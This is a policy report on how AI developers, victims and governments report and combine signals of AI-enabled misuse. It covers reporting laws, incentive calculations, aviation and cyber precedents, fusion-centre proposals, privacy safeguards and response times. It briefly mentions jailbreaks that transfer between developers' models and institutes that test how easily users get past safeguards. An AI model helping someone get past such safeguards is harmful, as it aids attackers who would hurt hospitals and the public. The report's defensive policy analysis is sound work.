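In the first section's example, the hospital company's analyst confirmed the intrusion 76 hours after it began, and the attackers were ready to lock the files at hour 96. A warning sent at the 24-hour limit would reach the authorities at hour 100, and a report sent at the 72-hour limit at hour 148. Both would be too late to help that hospital, though they could still protect the next one. California's limit is longer still, at 15 days, or 360 hours.

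A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look very hard. New York's wording reduces the problem slightly, because a company that has the facts cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion from them, but it does not help if the company never collected the facts.

### An attack stopped in time

Suppose a group uses a hosted model to break into a hospital company, and the developer closes the group's accounts before the group locks any files. Nobody is hurt and no ward closes.

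The developer would not have to report this in California, and probably not in New York, because no harm resulted. The 24-hour rule does not change that, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Read literally, it creates no duty to warn anyone about an attack before it causes its first death.

Even a catastrophic attack might fall outside these laws. A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the 2025 espionage campaign, people still made a few of the important decisions. A developer's lawyers could argue that this was meaningful oversight, and that a similar attack would not be reportable even if it did $2 billion in damage. The wording suits an AI agent acting alone better than misuse, where a person normally gives the orders.

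The EU AI Act also requires a report only if an incident causes harm. A developer that had signed the code would probably still have to report the break-in within five days, because it is itself a serious cybersecurity breach involving the developer's model. If the developer had closed the accounts before the group got in, the code would probably not apply either.

A hospital in the European Union would have to report the intrusion under NIS2 once it knew of it, because NIS2 covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption. The hospital would therefore be the party most certain to report, but it may not know that an AI model was involved. CIRCIA's proposed rule is narrower and generally requires a substantial loss or disruption, so a US hospital that removed the intruders in time might not have to report, unless they had come in through a compromised supplier.

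### A biology project with no proven intent

The second test case is a scientist like the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report, whose questions worry the developer's staff but show no sign of a harmful aim.

| Rules | Attack stopped after the break-in | Suspicious biology project |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Probably, by the developer | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
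| RAISE Act | Probably not | No |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably not | No |
| NIS2 | Yes, by the hospital | No |

None of the six would require a report. If the same scientist ordered worrying DNA from a certified US supplier after October 2027, the supplier would have to report the order if it could not resolve its concerns. A developer that had read weeks of the scientist's plans would not have to report them.

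US banks must report transactions they suspect are criminal, normally within 30 days, without having to prove a crime. The law protects them from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer. A similar rule for AI developers would alert people who can make enquiries about the biology project that a company cannot. It would also lead to many innocent scientists being reported, for the reasons given in the section on false alarms.

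The International Health Regulations offer a possible middle course. Under them, a country assesses an outbreak by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must report the outbreak, even if nobody yet knows the cause. A rule for developers could likewise combine signs such as an unusually dangerous organism, a hidden identity and a user's return after a ban, without asking staff to judge anyone's intent.

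### A protection that keeps expiring

Where no law requires a report, a company may still want to share what it knows. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

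The cyber information-sharing law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*) and has renewed it only for short periods. It was due to expire again in September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), so it was still in force in early December.

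The next chance for a long renewal is the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version contains a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long extension only if it also limits government contacts with social media companies. Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress for the ten-year extension, arguing that defenders share information quickly only when they are sure of their legal position.

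The lapses are a rough test of that argument. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is one person's impression, based on companies that had already chosen to cooperate. It suggests that established partners trust each other enough to keep sharing for a while, and that newcomers need the legal promise more.

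Most AI developers are relative newcomers. Daniel thought the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an update, for example to include attempts to copy a model's abilities. The law concerns cyber threats, so it would probably not protect a developer that warned a competitor about a suspicious biologist.

### When does reporting pay?

A company that considers only its own interests will report when

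pF + B > L + R + S

Here p is the chance that the government will discover an unreported incident, and F is the penalty for having kept silent. B is the value of any help the company gets for reporting, such as a warning about the attackers' next move. On the other side, L is the expected cost of lawsuits and enforcement that the report brings on, R is the expected loss of reputation, and S is the cost of staff time. L and R count only the losses that reporting adds, because an incident that leaks would cause some of the same trouble anyway.

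Suppose the maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, and the company sees a 10% chance of discovery, so pF is $100,000. Government help is worth another $100,000. Reporting adds a 2% chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit, so L is $1 million. Lost customers cost $400,000 on average, and staff time costs $50,000. Reporting would therefore gain the company $200,000 and cost it $1.45 million, so it stays silent. It would stay silent even if discovery were certain, because the fine and the help together come to only $1.1 million.

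The maximum European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so even a 0.5% chance of paying it would outweigh the costs in this example. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company that expects a token fine will use a much smaller F.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that those who report in good faith will not be penalised for what they report. It reduces L, while confidentiality reduces R and audits raise p. The table adds these three measures to the example, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

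| Arrangement | pF | B | L | R | S | For reporting | Against | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 1,450 | No |
| Fine and audits | 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 500 | 1,450 | No |
| Fine, safe harbour and confidentiality | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 250 | No |
| The same, with twice as much help | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 300 | 250 | Yes |
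| The same, with audits instead of extra help | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 500 | 250 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a government might need several measures at once. They also show that useful help can replace audits, which would suit a country with no power to inspect a foreign developer.

Even a small audit can raise p. Suppose an auditor examines a random 5% of a developer's serious bans and searches all the rest if the sample contains an unreported incident. A developer hiding one incident has a 5% chance of exposure, while one hiding ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10), the figure used in the table.

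Employees can also expose an unreported incident. Under California's law, developers may not punish staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

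### Which protections the laws offer

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which reduces R, but the exemption doesn't protect developers from lawsuits. The state Attorney General can sue a developer under the Act, and may also see the developer's reports and pass them to the federal government. Nothing in the Act prevents the reports from being used against the developer. New York's new office may also share reports with that state's Attorney General.

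Under CIRCIA, regulators may not penalise a company on the basis of information they obtained only from its report, courts may not admit the report as evidence, and nobody may sue the company for submitting it. If a company stays silent and the agency has to send a subpoena, the agency may pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators. A company therefore faces greater legal risk from the same facts if it waits for the government to ask. NIS2 offers weaker protection, providing that notification alone does not increase a company's liability.

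Keeping reports confidential protects companies, but it also removes the public pressure that might make a careless company improve. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and company experts together to investigate major incidents, made its findings public. After Chinese hackers read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, the board published a report that blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". Egan and Nie credit this publicity for Microsoft's promise to adopt all 16 recommendations the board made to it. But the board could not compel companies to provide evidence, and a company that expects public blame has less reason to cooperate. The administration dissolved the board in early 2025. A government could keep early reports confidential and publish findings later, after investigators with the power to demand documents have established what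 happened.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their own company, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

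The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the case involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has collected about 2 million reports.

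Until 2001, air traffic controllers in Denmark risked punishment if they reported their own errors. A new law then made reporting compulsory, protected controllers from punishment and kept their reports confidential. Reports rose from 15 in the last year of the old system to 980 in the first year of the new one. Because the law introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures cannot show how much each contributed, but they do show that making reporting compulsory need not discourage it.

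Reporting is harder for AI developers than for pilots. Pilots report honest mistakes, and they are at risk themselves if nobody corrects the problem. A developer would be reporting a customer's deliberate act, and perhaps the failure of a product it sells against competitors. NASA's role in aviation reporting still carries over well, because developers might tell a body without enforcement powers things that they would not tell an official who can fine them. However, voluntary reports do not show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

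### Cyberattacks that victims kept quiet

The best measurement of how often victims of cyberattacks fail to report them comes from the FBI's infiltration of Hive, a ransomware gang. From July 2022 the FBI had secret access to Hive's systems and could compare the gang's victims with the reports the bureau had received. When the FBI shut Hive down in January 2023, its director said that only about 20% of the victims had gone to law enforcement.

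The silent victims missed out on valuable help. The FBI had copied Hive's decryption keys, which unlock victims' files, and gave them to more than 300 organisations under attack. According to the US Justice Department, the operation saved victims $130 million in ransom demands. But the FBI had to hide its access from the gang, so victims deciding whether to call could not know the keys existed. In the inequality, B was large, but victims expected it to be small. Once an operation is over, agencies that want more reports could publish examples of the help they gave.

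The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a company had hidden, compared with 0.7% after an attack that the company disclosed. Concealment may have angered investors, but the researchers' explanation is that managers hide the more serious attacks. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened, which is consistent with p mattering a great deal in managers' decisions.

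Uber faced legal consequences for hiding an incident. In 2016 it paid hackers $100,000 to keep quiet about the theft of data on 57 million people, and it told the public only a year later. It then paid $148 million to settle with US states, far more than any penalty in the Californian or New York AI laws, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief over the concealment.

### States that delay reporting outbreaks

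Governments also hold back, even when the law is clear, partly because reporting can hurt them. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the omicron variant of COVID-19, and the country reported it at once. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting variants. Omicron was already circulating elsewhere by then, but South Africa bore much of the harm because it had looked for the variant and reported it.

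In an earlier case, India announced an outbreak of plague in the city of Surat in 1994, and other countries stopped flights and refused Indian goods. The disease killed about 50 people, and estimates put the economic loss at up to $2 billion. The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot fine a country for silence, so the penalty for not reporting (F) is close to zero, while the loss from reporting (R) can reach billions of dollars. WHO's regulations discourage excessive travel and trade restrictions, but WHO cannot enforce that either.

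Narrow triggers made the problem worse. The first cases of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and the government sent WHO its first official report in February 2003. The regulations at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new disease. In 2005 WHO's members replaced the list with the four questions described above. They also let WHO act on news reports and other unofficial sources and ask the country to confirm them. That raises p without inspections, because a government that knows the news will leak gains less by delaying its report.

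A deploying country could similarly use reports of AI misuse from victims, cloud hosts and researchers as grounds to ask a foreign developer about particular accounts. The developer would then have to assume that the government might learn of an incident from someone else.

### A flood of trivial reports

Companies often object that a legal duty to report would overwhelm officials with unimportant reports. This happened to Britain's data protection regulator in 2018, when new European rules required organisations to report serious data breaches. It received about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of the callers had nothing they needed to report.

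Banking provides a larger example. A 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, the authorities followed up on 4% of the reports. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because officials may use a report without contacting the bank, and the institute wants lighter rules and so has an interest in a low figure. Even 4% would exceed the yield of most screens in the section on false alarms.

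The economist Előd Takáts has shown how high fines can cause this. A bank that pays for missing a crime and pays nothing for a needless report will report almost everything, and officials can then no longer tell which cases worried it. The inequality gives the same result. If a safe harbour and confidentiality remove L and R entirely, and the company expects no help, it will report a case that has a chance q of being reportable when

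q > S / (pF)

Suppose each report costs a company $5,000 in staff time, and failing to report an incident carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine. The company would save money by reporting anything with more than a 5% chance of being reportable. If the fine is $15 million, that threshold falls to 0.33%, so the company reports more real incidents but also many more doubtful ones.

Regulators can keep the number of reports manageable by giving examples of what not to report and asking companies to say how worried they are. They can also sort reports quickly, as NASA's analysts do when they read every pilot's report soon after it arrives and pick out the urgent ones. Cyber reporting will need similar sorting. When the US agency proposed the CIRCIA rule, it expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce some 210,000 reports by 2033. Under the AI laws, officials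 are more likely to receive too few reports, because so few events meet the laws' definitions.

### Lawyers, and what companies already share

Another objection is that a duty to report puts lawyers in charge of the investigation. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that this already happens after cyberattacks. In interviews with more than 60 specialists, they heard that lawyers often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to produce a final report at all, so that nobody can use the findings in court. As a result, both the company and everyone else learn less from the breach.

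Fear of lawsuits causes this behaviour even without a new reporting law. A duty to report with no safe harbour would probably make it worse, since each report could be used as evidence in court. CIRCIA addresses much of this concern by keeping reports out of court and ensuring that submitting one does not waive legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice confidential. California's law does not address the concern.

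Companies might also stop volunteering information that the law does not require. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish cases that no law obliges them to report, and a legal department could decide that it is safest to report only the minimum. Denmark's experience suggests that a legal duty to report can increase reporting overall if it protects those who report. American pilots also kept reporting voluntarily while accident reporting was compulsory. But in both cases individuals were reporting to a public body, so neither shows how a company behaves when its competitors read what it publishes.

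Better evidence on AI developers will come slowly. California must publish anonymised totals of the incident reports it receives every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. A low number in California could mean that little went wrong, that few events met the definition or that developers withheld reports. The state could begin to tell these explanations apart by asking each developer how many accounts it had banned for serious misuse and how many of those cases it had considered reporting.

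## Who would combine the signals, and within what limits?

Even if developers, suppliers and victims all reported what they noticed, most of their reports would look trivial on their own. Someone would have to compare them, which would require records about many people who have done nothing wrong.

### Three closed files

Suppose that on 10 March a developer bans a user who keeps asking how to grow and dry a dangerous bacterium. A student might ask the same questions, so the staff take no further action. On 14 April, a dealer in used laboratory equipment sells a fermenter and a spray dryer to a new company at a residential address. The dealer finds this odd, but small food businesses buy such machines too. On 20 May, a university discovers that someone used a stolen password to look through its microbiology department's freezer inventory. Nothing is missing, and the IT staff reset the password.

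Bayes' rule gives the odds that someone is planning an attack if the same person is behind all three events:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times more common a sign is among people planning an attack than among everyone else. Suppose five of a country's 50 million adults are planning a biological attack, so the starting odds are one to 10 million. Suppose also that all five show each sign, while only one in 100 other people does.

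| Signs known | People who show them | Chance that any one of them is a planner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three | 55 | 1 in 11 |

The police cannot visit 500,000 people, but they can visit 55.

The calculation assumes that the signs are unrelated among innocent people. But biologists are more likely than other people both to ask questions that lead to bans and to buy fermenters. If the purchase is only five times as common among planners as among other banned users, the final chance falls to about 1 in 200. Someone also has to match the files. The developer may know only an email address, the dealer only a company name and the university only an internet address. If nothing links these, no one can tell that the three files concern the same person.

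Past attempts to combine records have had mixed results. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators found that US agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. Congress set up the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004 to bring such information together. On Christmas Day 2009, a Nigerian man nearly blew up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned a US embassy, and intelligence agencies had other hints of a plot being prepared in Yemen. A White House review found that the government had enough information to uncover the plot, but its analysts had not connected it.

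The United States also has state and local fusion centres, which pool police and intelligence reports. In 2012, Senate investigators examined 13 months of the centres' reports to the federal government. Officials had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, some because they were useless and some because they might violate civil liberties. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot. The Department of Homeland Security called their findings out of date.

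### US agencies since June 2026

President Trump issued two directives on AI security in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued three days later, covers the military and intelligence agencies.

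The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real and helps distribute the fixes. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in reports. Defenders can learn from such a report how someone could break in, but not whether anyone has. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels.

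Outsiders have doubts even about this narrower task. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warns that banks that submit flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits.

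The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, gained the most from the directives. Its director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The memorandum also gave the NSA and other agencies until early October to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, but their stated purpose is to protect AI technology from theft and copying, so they may focus more on threats to developers than on what their customers do.

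CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gets its information mainly from victims. By June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* In October the White House started an AI task force that did not include CISA (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

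The Commerce Department's AI centre has voluntary agreements with developers to test their models. The order requires other agencies only to consult Commerce, and the memorandum does not mention the department. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

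| Body | What it can receive | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (Treasury) | Software flaws and fixes | No |
| NSA | Unreleased models to test; threat intelligence from willing companies | No |
| CISA | Incident reports from civilian federal agencies and from others that volunteer | Not until the CIRCIA rule takes effect |
| Commerce's AI centre | Models to test | No |
| FBI | Crime reports; flagged DNA orders from October 2027; companies' records | Yes, with the right legal order |

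In the invented case, the developer could tell the NSA about its ban, and the university could tell CISA about the stolen password. The dealer could call the FBI but probably would not, since selling a fermenter is legal. Neither directive assigns anyone to compare the three reports. The order also produced a voluntary framework for testing models. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Under the order, the framework concerns access to models before release, so it would not provide for that comparison.

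### Proposals for a central body

Researchers have proposed several bodies that could do more. They differ most in when they would act.

Two of the proposals would give warning before an attack, when someone discovers that a model can do something dangerous. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that "finders", such as company staff or independent testers, report the discovery to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", who can act on them. For example, if a model proved able to break into old industrial software, CISA could have the operators fix that software before criminals gained the same ability.

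A shorter version from the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, would place the coordinator in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. That bureau was already receiving mandatory reports from developers under an executive order that has since been revoked. The proposed budget is $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. There would be far more reports of misuse. Anthropic alone described 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year.

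Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, builds on the same design and adds a second layer borrowed from banking, where riskier banks must hold more capital. One of its three measures estimates how much harm a badly behaved model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) scores a model using C, the computing power used in training, A, how independently the model acts, and R, how many systems and users it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. If two models have the same C and A, but one has an R of 0.5 and the other 0.05, the first scores ten times as high and needs stricter controls. Comparing reports across companies could also reveal that a jailbreak found at one developer works on other developers' models. But the system would at first cover only models that developers use internally, leaving misuse by customers to a later phase.

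*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) relies more on people inside the companies. It proposes regular government interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants. In one of its scenarios, worried employees do not know whom in government to contact. A hotline would solve that problem within minutes, but only if someone had noticed something wrong. An emergency unit would then coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, and regular drills would test the arrangement.

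*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, which is the closest proposal to a surveillance system for misuse. Hersman, a former US defence official, wants a permanent classified channel between intelligence agencies and developers, starting with biological threats. Developers would report high-risk prompts and suspicious patterns of behaviour, and the government would tell them what dangerous groups were trying to obtain. The information from the government may be more useful, because a developer that knew which bacterium a group wanted could search its records of past bans for it, without anyone having to send thousands of files to Washington.

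Hersman also describes practical obstacles. Security clearances take a long time and are open only to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign. Companies can face penalties under export-control law for passing on weapons-related findings, so it is safer for them not to share. The centre would have to issue versions of its warnings with classified details removed so that more company staff could read them.

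Egan and Nie want an AI Security Review Board that would start work only after an incident. It would have full-time members from government, industry and civil society, and the power to demand evidence, which the old Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. Australia has modelled its own board on the old one. Such a board cannot help the victim of the attack it investigates, and the old board took nearly eight months to review the Microsoft intrusion. But the new board could find out how the developer, the dealer and the university each decided to close the file, which a centre busy with live warnings would seldom have time to do.

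| Proposal | Data | Legal power | Speed | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Dangerous capabilities | Mandatory reports, if Congress agrees | Before the public learns of the capability | Commerce's export-control bureau |
| Two-layer system | Capabilities, security breaches and risk scores for internal models | None at first | Before an attack; some controls tighten automatically | Commerce, as an illustration |
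| Emergency preparedness | What employees and inspectors know | Inspectors with privileged access | Minutes by hotline, longer by interview | A new emergency unit |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Suspicious behaviour, prompts and intelligence | None; companies join willingly | During an event | A new centre, home undecided |
| AI Security Review Board | Evidence from incidents | Subpoena | After an event | A new independent board |

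A government could have both a fusion centre and a review board, but it should keep them separate, because fear of public blame discourages early warnings. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) makes a related case for putting one existing agency, the Commerce Department's AI centre, in charge of AI risks across government. The June directives gave that centre a much smaller role.

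### A country without a leading developer

If the three events happened in a country with no leading developer, the purchase and intrusion records would be in that country, but the developer's records would be abroad.

The British and American AI institutes are of limited help here. They test what models can do and how easily users get past the safeguards, so another government could learn from them which attacks to expect, but they do not normally learn which customers are misusing a model. Even Britain's access to models depends on American goodwill. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them.

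Intelligence partners might share more. Hersman suggests that the fusion centre could begin with Britain and later include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other Five Eyes countries. Most other governments already know much less than these countries about biological and similar threats, and Hersman expects the gap to widen. NSPM-11 calls for a strategy for sharing intelligence findings about foreign AI technology with allies, so an ally attacked by someone using an American model would need a different channel.

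The United States has proposed one such channel to China. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) describes it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Smaller countries would gain little from an arrangement between two powers.

Nuclear safety offers a better precedent. In April 1986, Swedish power-station staff found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes. Soviet officials admitted the Chernobyl accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion. Within months, governments agreed on a treaty that requires countries to report a nuclear accident to any other country it could affect. An equivalent treaty for AI would require the developer's home country to warn any country where a banned user appeared to be planning an attack.

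Without a treaty, a country where a model is deployed could use its own law to require any developer that sells there to keep records for a set time and staff a contact point day and night. A country with a large market can enforce this more easily, because a developer might leave a small one. Requests through foreign courts are slow. In 2013, a US presidential review group found that foreign governments waited about ten months on average for records held in the United States. Britain and Australia have since made agreements that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies in serious criminal cases. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, also run round-the-clock contact points through which police can ask another country to preserve data.

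A country can use its own sensors, such as emergency-department records, sewage samples and network monitoring, without anyone's permission, but they usually reveal an attack only after it has begun. A small country can also compare its domestic files with little effort. If it had a tenth of the population in the example, only five or six people would show all three signs. One office receiving reports from the health service, the cyber response team and equipment dealers could check them all within a week.

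### The privacy objection

A body that could connect the three files could also watch many innocent people. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts, marriages and trouble with the law. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts sending 200 messages each a month, a program that scans everything would scan 20 billion messages a month, nearly all of them harmless. The first screen in that example wrongly flagged about 100,000 accounts. Developers already run such programs for their own purposes, but a company normally does nothing worse to its customers than close their accounts, while a state can arrest them, deport them or stop them from flying.

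Officials may use a database built to stop biological attacks for other purposes. US law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI may search part of that collection for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper FBI searches, including one for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials with access to records of AI conversations might want to search them for evidence of tax fraud or illegal immigration, or to identify the organisers of a protest.

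Fear of monitoring can also change what people read and ask. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. Most of those readers were presumably students, journalists and other curious people. Vaccine researchers would have more reason to worry. If they switched to open-weight models to avoid suspicion, medical research might suffer, and developers could no longer monitor any attackers who switched with them.

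Pooled records also attract thieves. In late November 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which receives banks' suspicious activity reports, took some systems offline after an intruder gained access. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) notes that the CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. A stolen list of suspected bioweapon makers could ruin scientists who had done nothing wrong and alert real bioweapon makers that they were under suspicion.

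The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but leaves the agencies' own heads responsible for compliance. It creates no right enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's assurances "lip service".

### What each safeguard costs in detection

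Hersman would have companies report only information relevant to a threat, without logs that identify users. This protects the privacy of nearly everyone. But in the invented case, the centre would learn that somebody had asked about drying a bacterium and could not connect that person to the fermenter, so the chance would stay at 1 in 100,000.

Coded identifiers could restore much of what this loses. Each company would turn its customers' phone numbers and email addresses into codes, using a secret key that an independent body controlled. Without a secret key, anyone with a computer could encode every possible phone number and look up the owners. The centre would compare the codes and ask for a name only when the same code appeared on several companies' lists. The method would still miss an attacker who used a different phone number and email address for each step.

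If companies reported only totals, the centre would hold no personal data. Suppose ten developers each ban about 40 users a week for biology questions. Each count typically varies by about six by chance, so nobody would notice five extra bans at one company. If all ten had five extra, the combined count would rise from 400 to 450, while chance typically moves it by only about 20. Totals can therefore reveal a broad campaign that no single developer could see, but they would miss someone working alone, who would add only one ban to the 400.

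Deleting old records limits what can be stolen or misused. The sale came 35 days after the ban, and the intrusion came 36 days after the sale, so if the centre deleted each file after 30 days, it would never hold two of the three files at once. Keeping files for 90 days would be long enough to hold all three together, but a group that spent a year preparing could still go undetected.

Under a warrant requirement, the centre would need a judge's approval to learn a user's name or read their conversations. In an urgent case, a judge can decide within hours. That delay matters little for a biological plot that takes months, but it could use up much of a hospital's 90-hour window. The legal standard may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. American judges require probable cause, which courts have declined to define as a percentage, and a 1 in 11 chance is probably too low. Police could still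 visit the buyer of the fermenter and ask what it was for. A country could also set a lower standard for learning a name than for reading conversations, so that investigators see the most private material last.

Hersman's firewall would stop officials from using companies' reports to punish anyone and would keep the centre separate from the police, so companies and users would have less to fear from the centre. But a centre that could never call the police could not stop an attacker. The firewall needs an exception for serious danger to life, which officials will be tempted to stretch. Limiting the exception to a short list of offences set out in law would make that harder, but the centre would then have to ignore evidence of other crimes, including some the public would want it to report.

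Independent oversight reduces detection only slightly if the overseers mostly check searches afterwards. After complaints from the court and Congress, the FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Some of the searches it stopped running may have been useful. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from a single investigation into foreign hackers, where the FBI was looking for potential victims to warn. Overseers of an AI centre should therefore count the warnings that a rule prevents as well as the abuses. They could use planted test cases to estimate both.

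## Once an alarm is confirmed, is there still time to act?

Suppose a fusion centre has matched the three files and a judge has let investigators learn the user's name. Someone still has to act before the intervention window closes. The time left is

time left = W − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

where W is the window and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the delays up to the first trace, the alarm and the verification. The response is in time only if the fourth delay, d₄, is shorter than the time left. In the first section's example, the hospital company had 14 hours left after verification, and its managers took 16.

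### How long each action takes

| Action | Who can order it in the United States | Time to take effect | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | The developer | Minutes (assumed) | Yes, but the user now knows |
| Withdraw a hosted model | The developer; the Commerce Department, on disputed legal grounds | Under five hours (measured once, in June 2026) | Yes |
| Warn likely targets | Anyone who knows, usually CISA or the FBI | Hours (assumed) | No, and a false warning costs trust |
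| Isolate a network | Its owner | Minutes for one machine, hours for a hospital company (assumed) | Yes, after some disruption |
| Fix a software flaw | The software's maker, then everyone who runs it | Two weeks (default deadline for federal agencies in a 2021 directive) | Usually |
| Arrest a suspect | Police, with probable cause | Hours to months (assumed) | Yes, but accomplices now know |
| Hand out antibiotics | State and local health departments | 48 hours for a whole city (official target) | Side effects remain |
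| Restrict contact | Mainly state and local authorities | About one incubation period before new cases fall (assumed) | Yes, but the economic losses remain |

The people who confirm an alarm often lack the power to act on it. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a machine, but it can only advise a private hospital. In April 2021 the FBI got court permission to delete intruders' tools from hundreds of private email servers. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six weeks earlier, but installing it did not remove intruders who were already inside.

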